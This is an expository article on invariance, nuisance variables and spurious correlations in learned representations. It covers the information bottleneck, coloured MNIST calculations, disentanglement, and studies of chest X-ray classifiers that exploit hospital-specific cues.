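# Invariance and Nuisance Variables in Learned Representations

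## Representations, signal and nuisance

In machine learning, a representation is the internal code that a model computes from an input and uses to make a prediction. Work on invariance concerns which changes to the input should leave that code, or at least the prediction, unchanged. Puli, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) that photographs mostly show cows on grass and penguins near snow. A model trained on such photographs to tell cows from penguins can do well by detecting only the grass and snow, but it will then label a cow in a snowy field as a penguin. Because few ordinary test pictures show cows in snow, the model can score about as well as one that recognises cows.

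*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports an experiment with photographs of cows and birds. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, learned from pictures in which the background correlated with the animal, cows with grass and birds with water. On test pictures of cows on water and birds on grass, it got 59.9% right. A second network, trained on equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, got 80.2% of the same test pictures right. Its remaining errors probably have other causes, such as overfitting, since it got 99.1% of its training pictures right.

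### The parts of a model and of its input

Let x be the input, here a photograph, and y its label, the answer the model should give. The model computes a representation r(x), usually a vector; in a neural network this might be the activations of one inner layer. The last step, a readout that is often linear, turns r(x) into a prediction. The predictor f(x) is both steps together. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) also divides a model into a data representation and a classifier on top of it. The division matters in practice because many users take r from a large pretrained network, freeze it, and train only a readout for their own task. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) allows r(x) to be random, provided that its distribution depends on x alone. Under that condition, computing r(x) can lose or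 rearrange the information x carries about the label, but cannot add any.

The signal s is the part of the input that the representation should capture for the task, and a nuisance z is a variable that affects the input but should not affect the prediction. In the example of cows and penguins, s is the animal and z is the background. The task determines which is which, since a model that classifies habitats would need the grass and could ignore the cow. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of representations in the brain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, where the feature of interest differs from every other feature only in being the one under investigation.

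A good representation of the signal may also carry the nuisance. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 networks that turn small images of tissue into vectors. On its main benchmark, simple classifiers given only those vectors distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 0.93 to 0.99. They also identified which medical centre had supplied the tissue, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00, because centres stain and scan their slides differently. Networks that are equally accurate on the signal can still differ in how much the nuisance affects the distances between vectors. Two of the networks, CONCH and Hibou-L, both scored 0.97 on tumours. For each image, the paper compared the nearest neighbours of the same tissue type from other centres with the nearest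 neighbours of the other tissue type from the same centre. The neighbours of the same tissue type were no closer for 22.5% of images in CONCH and 99.3% in Hibou-L.

General-purpose image models show something similar. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto random backgrounds and compared the vector for the whole scene with the sum of the vectors for object and background. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text, and 0.66 to 0.75 for other networks of comparable design. So the background remains in the scene vector as a nearly separate, added component. This alone doesn't prove that predictions depend on the background, but there is stronger evidence from Waterbirds, a benchmark that puts water birds and land birds on backgrounds of either kind.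 Without further training, CLIP labelled 74.5% of the birds correctly on average but only 51.3% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would get about 50%, and SigLIP 2 had similar results.

### Invariance to a group of transformations

The oldest and cleanest definition of invariance applies to transformations that form a group. A group is a set of transformations in which any two, one after the other, amount to another member of the set, one member leaves everything alone, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. A predictor f is invariant to the group G if

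f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g in G and every input x.

Shifting an image is the usual example. A shift of three pixels to the right followed by two more is a shift of five, and an equal shift to the left undoes it. On a finite image, this is exact only if the pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite one. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat wherever the cat sits in the frame, so a cat detector should be invariant to shifts.

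A network's design can guarantee invariance to shifts. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts rather than invariant. The layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Global pooling then sums or averages the responses over all positions. If h(u) is the response at position u, a shift by t turns it into h(u − t), and the sum over all u does not change. The network needs no training examples to acquire this invariance.

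Choosing a group of transformations for a representation to ignore assumes that they don't change the correct answer for the task. A pathologist can flip a tissue slide under the microscope without changing the diagnosis, but mirroring a road sign can change its meaning. *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* (2017) makes the same point about rotation. Turning a handwritten 6 far enough makes it a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to every angle can't tell them apart. It should be invariant to only a limited range of rotations.

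Backgrounds do not fit the definition. Replacing grass with snow has no inverse, since the new picture holds no record of which grass was there, and cows from two different meadows can end up in identical snow. One could define a group that swaps the words "grass" and "snow" in a description of the scene, but it would act on the description rather than on the pixels the network receives. Topic in a text does not fit either, because no rule turns any review of a war film into the matching review of a comedy, or recovers the original wording afterwards. Changing the scanner looks more like a transformation of the image, but a scanner that blurs or adds noise destroys detail that no later operation can restore. The scanner's effect also cannot be cropped out, because, as Puli and colleagues note of chest X-rays, it alters the entire image.

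No pooling step averages over such changes, so a network has to learn to ignore them. Achille and Soatto make this distinction, noting that careful architecture can handle simple geometric nuisances but not complex ones specific to a dataset. Theoretical work still often assumes that nuisance transformations form a group. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly for mathematical convenience, while noting that its results extend beyond groups.

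### Two meanings of "nuisance"

The literature uses the word *nuisance* in two ways, and they disagree about the grass under the cows.

Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label. They express independence through mutual information, I(y;z) = H(y) − H(y|z), where the entropy H measures uncertainty in bits and a fair coin has one bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning z reduces uncertainty about y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The animal's position in the frame would normally be a nuisance, but grass would not, because in ordinary photographs it is excellent evidence for a cow.

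Puli and colleagues apply the word to the grass. They consider a family of data sources, indexed by D, whose distributions all factor as

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | y, z).

Only the middle factor varies from source to source. How often cows stand on grass depends on where the pictures come from, but a cow on grass looks the same in all of them. A nuisance here may correlate strongly with the label, but the correlation does not hold in every source. Other examples include film reviews, where a director's name is associated with praise in the years when that director makes well-liked films. Such a variable is a confounded feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the data only because of a shared cause or the way people selected the examples.

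*Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reserves "nuisance" for variables independent of the label, such as lighting in face recognition. It uses "biasing factor" for a variable that correlates with the label but should not influence the decision, such as race or gender. The terms *independent nuisance* and *correlated nuisance* make the same distinction but count both kinds as nuisances. Whether a nuisance is independent or correlated depends as much on the data as on the variable. Background is correlated with the label in ordinary animal photographs but independent of it in the balanced set of cows and birds.

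Discarding an independent nuisance loses no information about the label, and a minimal representation, which keeps as little as the task allows, will tend to drop it automatically. A correlated nuisance helps prediction on the training data, so one cannot tell from those data alone that it should be removed. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that methods without annotations of z can remove only what does not correlate with the label, and that someone must supply annotations for the rest. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe the ideal representation as one with all the information about the label and none about the nuisance, and observe that dependence between the two may make this impossible. If r(x) determines y, then r(x) carries at least as much information about z as y does, and y carries some whenever the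 nuisance is correlated with the label.

Because cows tend to appear on grass, even a flawless cow detector carries some information about grass. Pohl and colleagues therefore define invariance with the signal held fixed. A representation r is invariant to a nuisance variable z if r does not depend on z given the signal s, or I(r;z|s) = 0. Their example is a neural response that might represent an apple's ripeness. If red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. An experimenter can vary the two separately by using a species that may be green when ripe.

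### Natural data and counterfactual pairs

Natural data are data as collected, with the correlations between signal and nuisance left intact. Scores on natural data can mislead about whether a model relies on the background, because the model can use the background to reach a right answer or make a mistake that has nothing to do with it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a model correctly identifies a water ouzel, a river bird, from the surrounding water. In the second, a model mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah even though it attends to the animal.

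A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in only one component, signal or nuisance, so any difference in the prediction is due to that component. If the same cow appears on grass and on snow, only the nuisance changes, and the prediction should stay the same. Staying the same when the nuisance changes is informally called counterfactual invariance. Replacing the cow with a penguin on the same grass changes the signal, so the prediction should change, a property called sensitivity.

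A model needs both invariance to nuisance variables and information about the label, because invariance alone is easy to achieve. A function that outputs "cow" for every picture is invariant to the background and everything else. Zhao and colleagues place the constant representation in the corner of their diagram where no information about the label or the nuisance remains. For groups of transformations, *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) rules it out by also requiring selectivity, which means that two inputs may share a representation only if one is a transformation of the other.

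Current models sometimes lack sensitivity to the signal. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on counting parts in ordinary images and in paired versions altered to make the number wrong, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while human accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. On ordinary images, a model can answer correctly by relying on the fact that rabbits have two ears, without counting them. The models' activations did contain part of the visual evidence for the right count, so a representation can be sensitive to a signal that the prediction does not reflect.

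### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues made these relations exact in an artificial dataset built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 have shape s = 0 and the digits 5 to 9 have s = 1. They set the label y equal to s, then flip it at random in a quarter of the images. They set the colour z equal to y, then flip it at random in some of the images, and colour the image red if z = 1 and green if z = 0. The fraction of flipped colours varies between environments, which are data sources that each have their own relation between nuisance and label. It is a fifth in one training environment, a tenth in the other, and nine tenths in the test environment.

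Fix the rate at a tenth and let the two labels be equally common. Shape then agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 90%. Because the colour depends on y and on nothing else about the digit, shape and colour are independent given y, so that p(s, z | y) = p(s | y) · p(z | y). Multiplying the rates gives the share of images of each kind, the same for both labels:

| | Colour agrees with y | Colour disagrees with y |
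|---|---|---|
| **Shape agrees with y** | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| **Shape disagrees with y** | 22.5% | 2.5% |

Shape is defined as the signal and colour as the nuisance, even though colour predicts the label better. Colour removes 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty about y, while shape removes 0.19. Colour is thus a correlated nuisance. The data also contain an independent nuisance, which is whether the colour matches the label, since a mismatch is equally likely for either value of y. Achille and Soatto prove that one can always write an input as a function of its label and some variable independent of the label. In this dataset that variable includes the mismatch. Colour itself is the nuisance of concern, but it falls outside their definition of a nuisance because it is correlated with the label.

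Many predictors give a graded score instead of a yes or no, and the usual measure of their performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means perfectly reversed ranking. Unlike mutual information, AUROC depends on the direction of the relationship between score and label. If the coloured digits are scored by redness, the AUROC is well above 0.5. If red and green are swapped in the dataset, the AUROC is equally far below 0.5, but the mutual information between colour and label is still 0.53 bits.

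## Sufficient and minimal representations

Achille and Soatto's definition of a nuisance excludes colour, and their main result depends on that exclusion. They show that a representation that keeps everything relevant to the label, and as little else as possible, will also ignore nuisances, even if nobody has specified them. The result doesn't hold for every kind of nuisance, so compression alone is not guaranteed to stop a network from relying on the grass under the cows.

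A representation r is sufficient for y if I(r;y) = I(x;y), meaning that it keeps all the information the input x carries about the label y. It is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(r;x), the information it carries about the input. A minimal representation can still be a long vector, since a vector of a thousand numbers that only ever takes two distinct values carries at most one bit. If every photograph clearly shows either a cow or a penguin, and the label is which animal it shows, a minimal sufficient representation assigns one value to every cow picture and a different value to every penguin picture.

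The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, turns these two aims into one quantity to minimise:

H(y|r) + βI(r;x).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains given r. The second is β times the number of bits that r carries about the input. As β approaches zero, the best r is a minimal sufficient representation. With a larger β, the best r also leaves out information about the label when keeping it would raise the second term more than it lowers the first. The usual cross-entropy loss for training classifiers corresponds to the first term, so the second acts as an added penalty.

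### Why compression should remove nuisances

Suppose that z is independent of y, and that r depends on both only through x, as it must if a model computes r from the input. Then every sufficient r satisfies

I(r;z) ≤ I(r;x) − I(x;y).

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Processing an input cannot add information, so r carries no more information about the pair (y, z) than about x: I(r;y,z) ≤ I(r;x).
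2. Information about the pair splits into two parts, I(r;y,z) = I(r;z) + I(r;y|z). Rearranging gives I(r;z) ≤ I(r;x) − I(r;y|z).
3. Because z is independent of y, H(y|z) = H(y). Learning z in addition to r cannot increase the uncertainty about y on average, so H(y|r,z) ≤ H(y|r). Together these give I(r;y|z) ≥ I(r;y).
4. Because r is sufficient, I(r;y) = I(x;y). Substituting this into step 2 gives the bound.

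The right-hand side is the information in r beyond its information about the label. If this excess is zero, r contains no information about any independent nuisance, including nuisances nobody has identified.

Achille and Soatto also show that the excess information in a sufficient representation r is, up to a residual ε, information about some independent nuisance z. For that nuisance, I(r;z) = I(r;x) − I(x;y) − ε, where ε lies between zero and H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the input. They mostly ignore ε, since an image usually determines its label. In that case ε is zero, and a sufficient representation is invariant to all independent nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

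The ordinary training loss contains no term for minimality, so it has to come from something else, and one candidate is a bottleneck. Suppose a network computes a layer r₁ from x, and the next layer r₂ from r₁ alone. All the information r₂ carries about x has passed through r₁, so I(r₂;x) ≤ I(r₁;r₂). If a pooling step keeps I(r₁;r₂) small and r₂ is still sufficient, r₂ can carry little information about nuisances. Noise can have the same effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes similar inputs harder to tell apart in the next layer. Noise in the weights also limits how much information a layer can transmit.

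Stacking layers helps because each layer can lose information about a nuisance z but cannot regain it, so the last layer is at least as insensitive to nuisances as any before it. Achille and Soatto warn that this is useful only if the last layer remains sufficient, which is harder to achieve in deeper networks.

They tested the prediction on handwritten digits partly covered by ten small squares in random positions. They trained classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on the information stored in the weights. They estimated I(r;z), where z is the pattern of squares, by training a second network to judge whether a representation and a pattern belonged together. With stronger penalties, the representation contained less information about the squares but the same amount about the digit. The estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. More importantly, the random positions made the squares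 independent of the digit, so the experiment satisfied the theory's premise by construction.

### A nuisance that predicts the label

The premise I(y;z) = 0 enters at step 3. Without it, H(y|z) is smaller than H(y) by exactly I(y;z), and the same argument gives only

I(r;z) ≤ I(r;x) − I(x;y) + I(y;z).

If the nuisance is correlated with the label, even a representation with no excess information may carry as much information about the nuisance as the label does. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as independent of the label. They considered requiring only that a nuisance z add nothing about y once x is given, I(y;z|x) = 0, but rejected this condition as too weak because every variable would count as a nuisance whenever the input determines the label. They say that invariance keeps a classifier from overfitting to spurious correlations between nuisance and label in the training set. Under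 their definition, however, such correlations can only arise by chance in a finite sample and would fade with more data, unlike the correlation between cows and grass.

The coloured digits, again with a tenth of the colours flipped, show what this means in numbers. Shape and colour together give I(y;s,z) ≈ 0.60 bits, compared with 0.19 for shape alone and 0.53 for colour alone. The joint figure follows from the probability of the label for each combination:

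| Shape | Colour | Share of images | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | red | 35% | 96.4% |
| s = 0 | red | 15% | 75% |
| s = 1 | green | 15% | 25% |
| s = 0 | green | 35% | 3.6% |

In the 70% of images where shape and colour point to the same label, 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, compared with 0.81 bits in the other 30%. The weighted average is 0.40 bits. Since the label originally had one bit of uncertainty, shape and colour together provide 0.60 bits of information about it.

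All four probabilities differ, so a representation that merged any two combinations would lose information about the label. The minimal sufficient representation therefore has to keep the image's combination, including its colour, and discards everything else, such as the handwriting.

A higher price on information does not help. These are the costs of four simple representations, in bits:

| What r keeps | I(r;x) | H(y\|r) |
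|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 1.88 | 0.40 |
| Colour only | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Shape only | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 |

Of these four, keeping both features minimises the bottleneck objective when β is below about 0.08. Keeping colour alone is best from there up to about 0.53, and keeping nothing is best above that. Keeping shape alone is never best, because shape takes as much information to encode as colour and predicts less. As β increases, the optimal representation therefore drops shape, which is the signal, before colour, which is the nuisance.

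The colour determines the most probable label, whatever the shape. A readout trained on these data is therefore 90% accurate, but its accuracy falls to 10% in the test environment, where nine tenths of the colours are flipped. The representation is still sufficient there, since it keeps both features. The readout fails because it relies on the relation between colour and label, which has reversed.

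The example also shows that ε is not always negligible. Shape and colour agree with each other in 70% of images for either label, so their agreement is independent of y and is a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition. The minimal sufficient representation still contains all 0.88 bits of information about this agreement, because the agreement determines how confident the prediction should be. The excess information is 1.88 − 0.60 = 1.28 bits, which leaves ε = 1.28 − 0.88 = 0.40 bits, its maximum in this example.

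### When the signal settles the label

The conclusion changes if the labels contain no random flips, so that shape determines the label exactly, while colour still agrees with it 90% of the time. Shape then provides the full bit of information about y, and the minimal sufficient representation has two values, one for each shape. Keeping colour as well would make the representation 0.47 bits larger without adding any information about y.

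Like the flawless cow detector, this representation still carries information about its nuisance, here 0.53 bits. The original bound fails because it would put this figure at zero, while the corrected bound holds with equality. Given the shape, however, the representation carries no information about colour, which is the kind of invariance Pohl and colleagues ask for.

Clear photographs of cows are closer to this case than to the noisy digits. The animal determines the label and the grass is redundant, so a minimal representation may drop the grass. But training may not find the best possible representation. A network that has learned colour already gets 90% of the labels right, and whether it also learns shape depends partly on which features gradient descent tends to learn. If colour matched the label in every training image, representations of shape alone and of colour alone would both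 be sufficient and minimal, and the objective would not favour either.

### Whether deep networks compress

Researchers have disputed since 2017 whether ordinary training produces compressed representations. That year, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked I(r;x) and I(r;y) in the layers of a small network as it learned. They reported that both rose during a fitting phase, and that I(r;x) then fell during a longer compression phase. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and suggested that this compression explained why deep networks generalise so well.

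Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase and traced it to the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. The original network used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The researchers measured information by sorting each unit's output into 30 bins. As the weights grow during training, more outputs fall in the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops towards one bit per unit. ReLU, a common alternative that sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, has no upper limit, and the ReLU networks showed no compression phase. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness from the updates.

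Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation can each occur without the other. A linear network generalised well without compressing, while tanh networks that had seen only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. In another experiment, they gave a linear network 30 inputs relevant to the task and 70 that contributed only noise. The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, even though the layer's total information about the input did not fall. So a network can learn to suppress an independent nuisance without any overall compression.

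The measurements are also a problem. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) points out that a network without internal noise can encode its input in arbitrarily fine differences between activations. I(r;x) is infinite for tanh units with continuous inputs, and for the 4,096 distinct inputs of the original experiment it is 12 bits throughout training for almost any weights. The reported changes therefore came from the binning. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned measure tracks how tightly the representations of inputs from the same class cluster together. When they added noise inside the network, I(r;x) became finite and fell in some cases, again as the clusters tightened.

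Later replies changed either the estimator or the quantity being estimated. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted the estimator to the range of each network's activity and found compression even in networks without saturating activation functions. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced I(r;x) with a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. Their measure showed compression for all five activation functions they tried, while I(r;x) showed it only for tanh. This does not settle the original dispute, because it concerns a different quantity, which they too estimated by binning.

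*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) is the cleanest recent test. It avoids the problem of infinite information by training 375 networks in which the units under study output only 0 or 1. Because 10,000 test images allow reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten units, Nothnagel and Geiger measured only narrow layers. In most experiments, a layer's information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. One network trained on MNIST finished with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that its representation had nearly collapsed to one pattern per digit, as minimality would require. However, compressed representations did not consistently generalise better, and the relationship between compression and generalisation varied with the task, the architecture and the regularisation.

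Large image networks lose information from layer to layer, but training is only partly responsible. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a layer's input a simple decoder could reconstruct from its output. In seven of the nine networks they tested, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance in the first layer's input but only 10% to 40% in the last layer's, excluding layers with single-pixel filters. They also compared trained layers with random ones of the same shape and found that the effect of training differed between architectures. How much a layer had to compress its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did.

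As of late 2026, the evidence supports compression in some networks, but not as a general law of training or as the general explanation of why networks generalise. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which extends the compression account to the training of large language models, acknowledges both objections. The dispute matters less for a correlated nuisance, since even a perfectly compressed representation of the coloured digits would keep the colour.

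### Disentanglement

Another approach is to keep the nuisance but confine it to its own part of the representation, where a readout can ignore it. Informally, a representation is usually called disentangled if separate components correspond to separate factors behind the data, such as shape and colour. Achille and Soatto define disentanglement as statistical independence between components and measure departures from it by total correlation, which is zero exactly when the components are independent. In their analysis of a single noisy layer, more noise in the weights lowers the sum of I(r;x) and the total correlation, so the noise that promotes minimality should also favour disentanglement.

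However, independence does not identify the factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if two independent factors have the same Gaussian distribution, rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces two new factors that are also independent and Gaussian, each an equal mixture of the originals. Either pair could have generated the same data, so a method that uses only the data cannot determine which pair did.

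Their experiments agreed with the theorem. The tested methods enforced the properties that their losses encouraged, but Locatello and colleagues could not identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. More disentangled representations also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), adds that whether a representation counts as disentangled can depend on the metric.

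When the factors are correlated, requiring independence can lead to the wrong components. Shape and colour in the noisy coloured digits share 0.12 bits of information, so a representation with one component for each is not disentangled in Achille and Soatto's sense. Replacing the shape component with one that records whether shape and colour agree makes the two components independent without losing information, but then neither component represents shape.

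Later definitions drop the requirement of independence. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that most bananas are yellow, so a component that encodes a banana's shape will also carry information about colour. This is not a defect in the representation. They instead require that a component carry no information about the other factors or the nuisances once its own factor is given. It must also contain all the information in the input about that factor, so that a user can ignore the other components.

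Almudévar and Ortega show that a component meets these requirements if it is sufficient and minimal for its factor, but they define minimality more strictly than Achille and Soatto do. The component must carry no information about the input beyond its factor, I(r;x|y) = 0, where y is now the factor. If the factor is shape, a component that records only shape meets this condition, even though it is correlated with colour. If the factor is the noisy label, no component that is informative about the label can meet it. Every image in that dataset could have either label, so a component that depends on the image only through the label would have to behave the same way for both labels, and would carry no information about the image or the label. The definition can therefore separate shape from colour only after someone has specified shape as the factor.

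## Correlation between nuisance and label

Arjovsky and colleagues chose how often colour would agree with the label in their digit images. In natural data, a nuisance can predict the label without anyone choosing the correlation, usually because something in the world affects both or because the people who assembled the dataset selected examples in a way that links them.

### Common causes and selection

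In chest X-rays, severity of illness links nuisance variables to the label. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and these patients are also more likely to have pneumonia, so the type of scanner predicts pneumonia without causing it. Posture may also predict pneumonia, according to *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, since the sickest patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand.

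Selection can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose COVID-19 is equally common at two hospitals. If a researcher takes only positive X-rays from one and only negative X-rays from the other, the hospital determines the label in the resulting dataset. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that developers had trained many published COVID-19 classifiers on data of this kind. A less obvious case is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with tissue slides from more than 140 institutions. Each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out, so the code determines the cancer type.

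A correlation caused by how the data were selected might not exist outside the dataset. If the nuisance and the label share a common cause, that cause may still operate when the model is deployed, though perhaps more weakly, so the nuisance may still predict the label.

### What changes between data sources

The family of distributions that Puli and colleagues define can describe both cases:

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | y, z).

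Only the middle factor, which is how often each nuisance accompanies each label, differs between sources. If the input reveals z exactly, as a digit's colour does, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of y = 1 into three terms:

ln [p_D(y=1 | x) / p_D(y=0 | x)] = ln [p(y=1) / p(y=0)] + ln [p_D(z | y=1) / p_D(z | y=0)] + ln [p(x | y=1, z) / p(x | y=0, z)].

Only the middle term depends on the source. A model trained on one source learns that source's middle term and applies it to other sources, where it may be wrong.

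Real sources can also differ in the base rate p(y). Pneumonia, for example, is far more common in some hospitals' X-rays than in others'. Puli and colleagues can adjust for this difference only if the new base rate is known. They also require every value of the nuisance to have nonzero probability with every label. A dataset that takes all its positives from one hospital and all its negatives from another violates this condition.

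For the coloured digits, the two labels are equally common, so the first term is zero. With the rate of flipped colours again fixed at a tenth, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 towards the label it indicates. Shape agrees 75% of the time and contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The contributions add because shape and colour are independent given the label. When they agree, the total is ln 27. When they conflict, the total is ln 9 − ln 3 = ln 3 in favour of the label colour indicates. Shape can therefore change the confidence of the prediction but never reverse it, so the best predictor on these data always follows colour.

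Its accuracy therefore equals the rate at which colour agrees with the label, wherever it is used:

| Colour agrees with y | Predictor learned at 90% | Shape alone | Best predictor for that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (natural data) | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% (colour random) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% (relation reversed) | 10% | 75% | 90% |

In the reversed source, the best predictor maps each colour to the opposite label. Shape alone gives the most accurate predictions only where colour agrees with the label between 25% and 75% of the time.

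The learned predictor is also confident when it is wrong. Its average log loss is 0.40 bits on natural data, 1.42 bits when colour is random and 2.45 bits when colour's relation to the label is reversed. A predictor that ignores the image and gives each label a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that uses only shape has a loss of 0.81 bits in all three sources.

Trained networks can behave as the calculation predicts. Puli and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on a version of the dataset with only the digits 0 and 1, and it scored 90% on held-out images and 10% on images with the relation reversed. The effect was weaker in photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background matched the bird in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. Accuracy fell from 91% to 66%, while a model trained on balanced backgrounds reached 90% on the test images.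 A network that followed only the background would have scored about 10%, so this one must also have learned a good deal about the birds.

### Why held-out data cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random before training. Because the model has never seen these examples, the test can detect memorisation. But they come from the same p_D as the training examples, so colour agrees with the label in 90% of them too. The held-out score estimates accuracy under p_D, and a larger held-out set only makes that estimate more precise. A predictor that follows colour scores 90%, and one that follows shape scores 75%. This ranking is correct under p_D, but a developer who uses it to choose between models will pick the colour predictor, which fails when the relation between colour and label changes.

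Held-out images can show whether a predictor follows colour or shape if someone has recorded each image's colour. On the 10% of images whose colour disagrees with the label, a predictor that follows colour is always wrong, while one that follows shape is still right 75% of the time. The overall score doesn't show this difference because it averages over all the images. If colour and label are perfectly correlated, there are no images on which they disagree, so this comparison is impossible.

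### Chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the effect in hospital data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2% pneumonia rate), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) and a network of hospitals in Indiana (1.0%). A convolutional network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

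Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking the held-out images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, identified it correctly in more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. It relied partly on metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images, the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from any one of, on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an image.

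The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how the researchers derived the labels, so Zech and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the division of the pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
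|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on and the lower it scored in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals, because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlap. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals did somewhat better in Indiana than networks trained on either one (0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756), so it evidently still learned about lungs while exploiting the hospital.

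Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates differed: 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

DeGrave and colleagues studied a more extreme case. Like the developers of earlier COVID-19 classifiers, they took positive X-rays from an online collection of images, many from the figures of scientific publications, and negative ones from NIH, so the source determined the label. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia. The drop was the same for simpler networks. It was also the same when the positive test images were limited to those in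 which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely explanation.

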